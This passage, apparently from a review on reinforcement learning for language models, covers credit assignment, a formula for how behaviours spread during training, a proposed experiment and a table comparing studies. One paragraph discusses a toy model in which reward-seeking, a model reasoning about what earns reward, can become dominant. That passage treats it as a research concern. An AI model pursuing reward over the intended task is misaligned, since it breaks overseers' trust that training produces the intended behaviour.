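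Work on training tasks is consistent with Zhang and Khattab's argument, because it improves composition using only final grades. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Schapire, Foster and Krishnamurthy study a simple problem, predicting a machine's state after a long series of inputs. They prove that a curriculum that repeatedly splits long sequences into shorter ones makes the problem easier to learn from an outcome checker. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO handled new combinations better than imitation did, particularly the more complex ones. Imitation had overfitted the combinations that were frequent in training. The experiments used both a right-or-wrong reward and one with extra feedback on composition, but such feedback changes what earns a reward as well as how precisely credit is assigned.

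### Measuring why a trait spreads

These arguments make different predictions about which habits become common during training, so it would help to measure the causes. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in December. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is mainly used in safety, where developers want to know which pressure makes a misaligned trait spread so that they can remove the cause. The paper reports that the framework held up in tests on different training pipelines and models. Apollo Research and its co-authors hope that measurements will give researchers a shared basis for comparing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

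The *Beam Model Technical Report* contains a separate but related formula, which Reflection borrowed in part from population genetics. If a behaviour occurs in a share $q$ of the rollouts and those rollouts have the average advantage $\bar A$, then one batch raises the behaviour's log-weight by

$$c\,q\,\bar A$$

where $c$ is a constant of the training recipe. In the earlier example, rollouts with a check and rollouts with the remark both have an average advantage of +0.41 after division by the standard deviation. Checking has a share of 0.5 and gains 0.20$c$. The remark has a share of 0.45 and gains 0.18$c$, so it spreads almost as fast, although its ideal credit is zero.

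The formula gives this result because it measures association. Advantages average zero within a group, so $q\bar A$ is the covariance between having the behaviour and the advantage. That is enough to predict which behaviours will spread, but testing whether a behaviour causes success requires an intervention, such as deleting the remark from a trace and having the policy continue from there.

Reflection compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs. Behaviours often changed greatly in frequency during reinforcement learning. A behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted these changes more accurately than starting frequency alone.

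A formula of this kind also shows how varied tasks could favour general habits. Suppose one habit helps on all of 100 kinds of task and another helps just as much on only one kind. If both are equally common where they help, the general habit has 100 times the share of all rollouts and gains 100 times as fast. *Physics of RL*, a post with a mathematical toy model, reaches a similar conclusion about reward-seeking, in which a model reasons explicitly about what will earn reward. Even if such reasoning is rare at the start, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominant, so general habits are not always desirable. A reader's comment on the post adds that this requires what the model learns in one environment to carry over to the others, which is the point in dispute.

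### An experiment that would decide the matter

To test whether credit assignment itself affects generality, a team could train copies of one model on the same prompts with the same checker, as follows.

1. Vary only the credit method. One group of runs gives every token in a trace the same advantage, another uses a value model with a low lambda, and a third measures step values by resampling. A control group shuffles the measured credits among the steps of each trace, to test whether uneven credit alone has an effect.
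2. Compare the models when they reach the same training accuracy, and again when they have moved equally far from the starting model. A method that needs fewer updates may transfer better simply because it disturbs fewer existing skills.
3. Test them on untrained subjects and open-ended requests, with the answer format held fixed. Include problems on which a harmless training habit, such as the whole-number remark, leads to errors.
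4. Repeat everything with larger batches. If imprecise credit only adds noise, its disadvantage should shrink as the number of rollouts grows.

Each method also needs runs with several random seeds. If transfer scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, detecting a two-point difference between methods at two standard errors takes eight runs per method. Benchmarks whose scores vary more, as GPQA's did for Yin and colleagues, may need many more runs.

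No study covered so far meets all these conditions, but several meet some of them.

| Study | What changed | Equal accuracy on the trained subject | Tests outside that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues (VinePPO) | Credit method | Yes | No |
| Yuan and colleagues (VC-PPO) | Credit method | No | Science questions |
| Samanta and colleagues (SRPO) | Credit method and some of the training text | Roughly, with Qwen | Science and everyday reasoning |
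| Yin and colleagues | Prompts and reward | No | Code and conversation |

VinePPO's higher test accuracy at equal training accuracy is evidence that more precise credit helps a model generalize, but this evidence covers only new problems of the same kind. VC-PPO suggests that the benefit may not extend to other subjects, because its lead over GRPO in mathematics did not carry over to science questions.

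Samanta and colleagues come closest to a positive result. After training on olympiad mathematics, Qwen scored about 19 points higher on physics with SRPO than with GRPO. But neither method had improved Qwen's mathematics performance, so it is unclear what mathematical skill could have transferred. Regrading the saved physics answers with a checker that ignores format would show how much of the gap comes from formatting.
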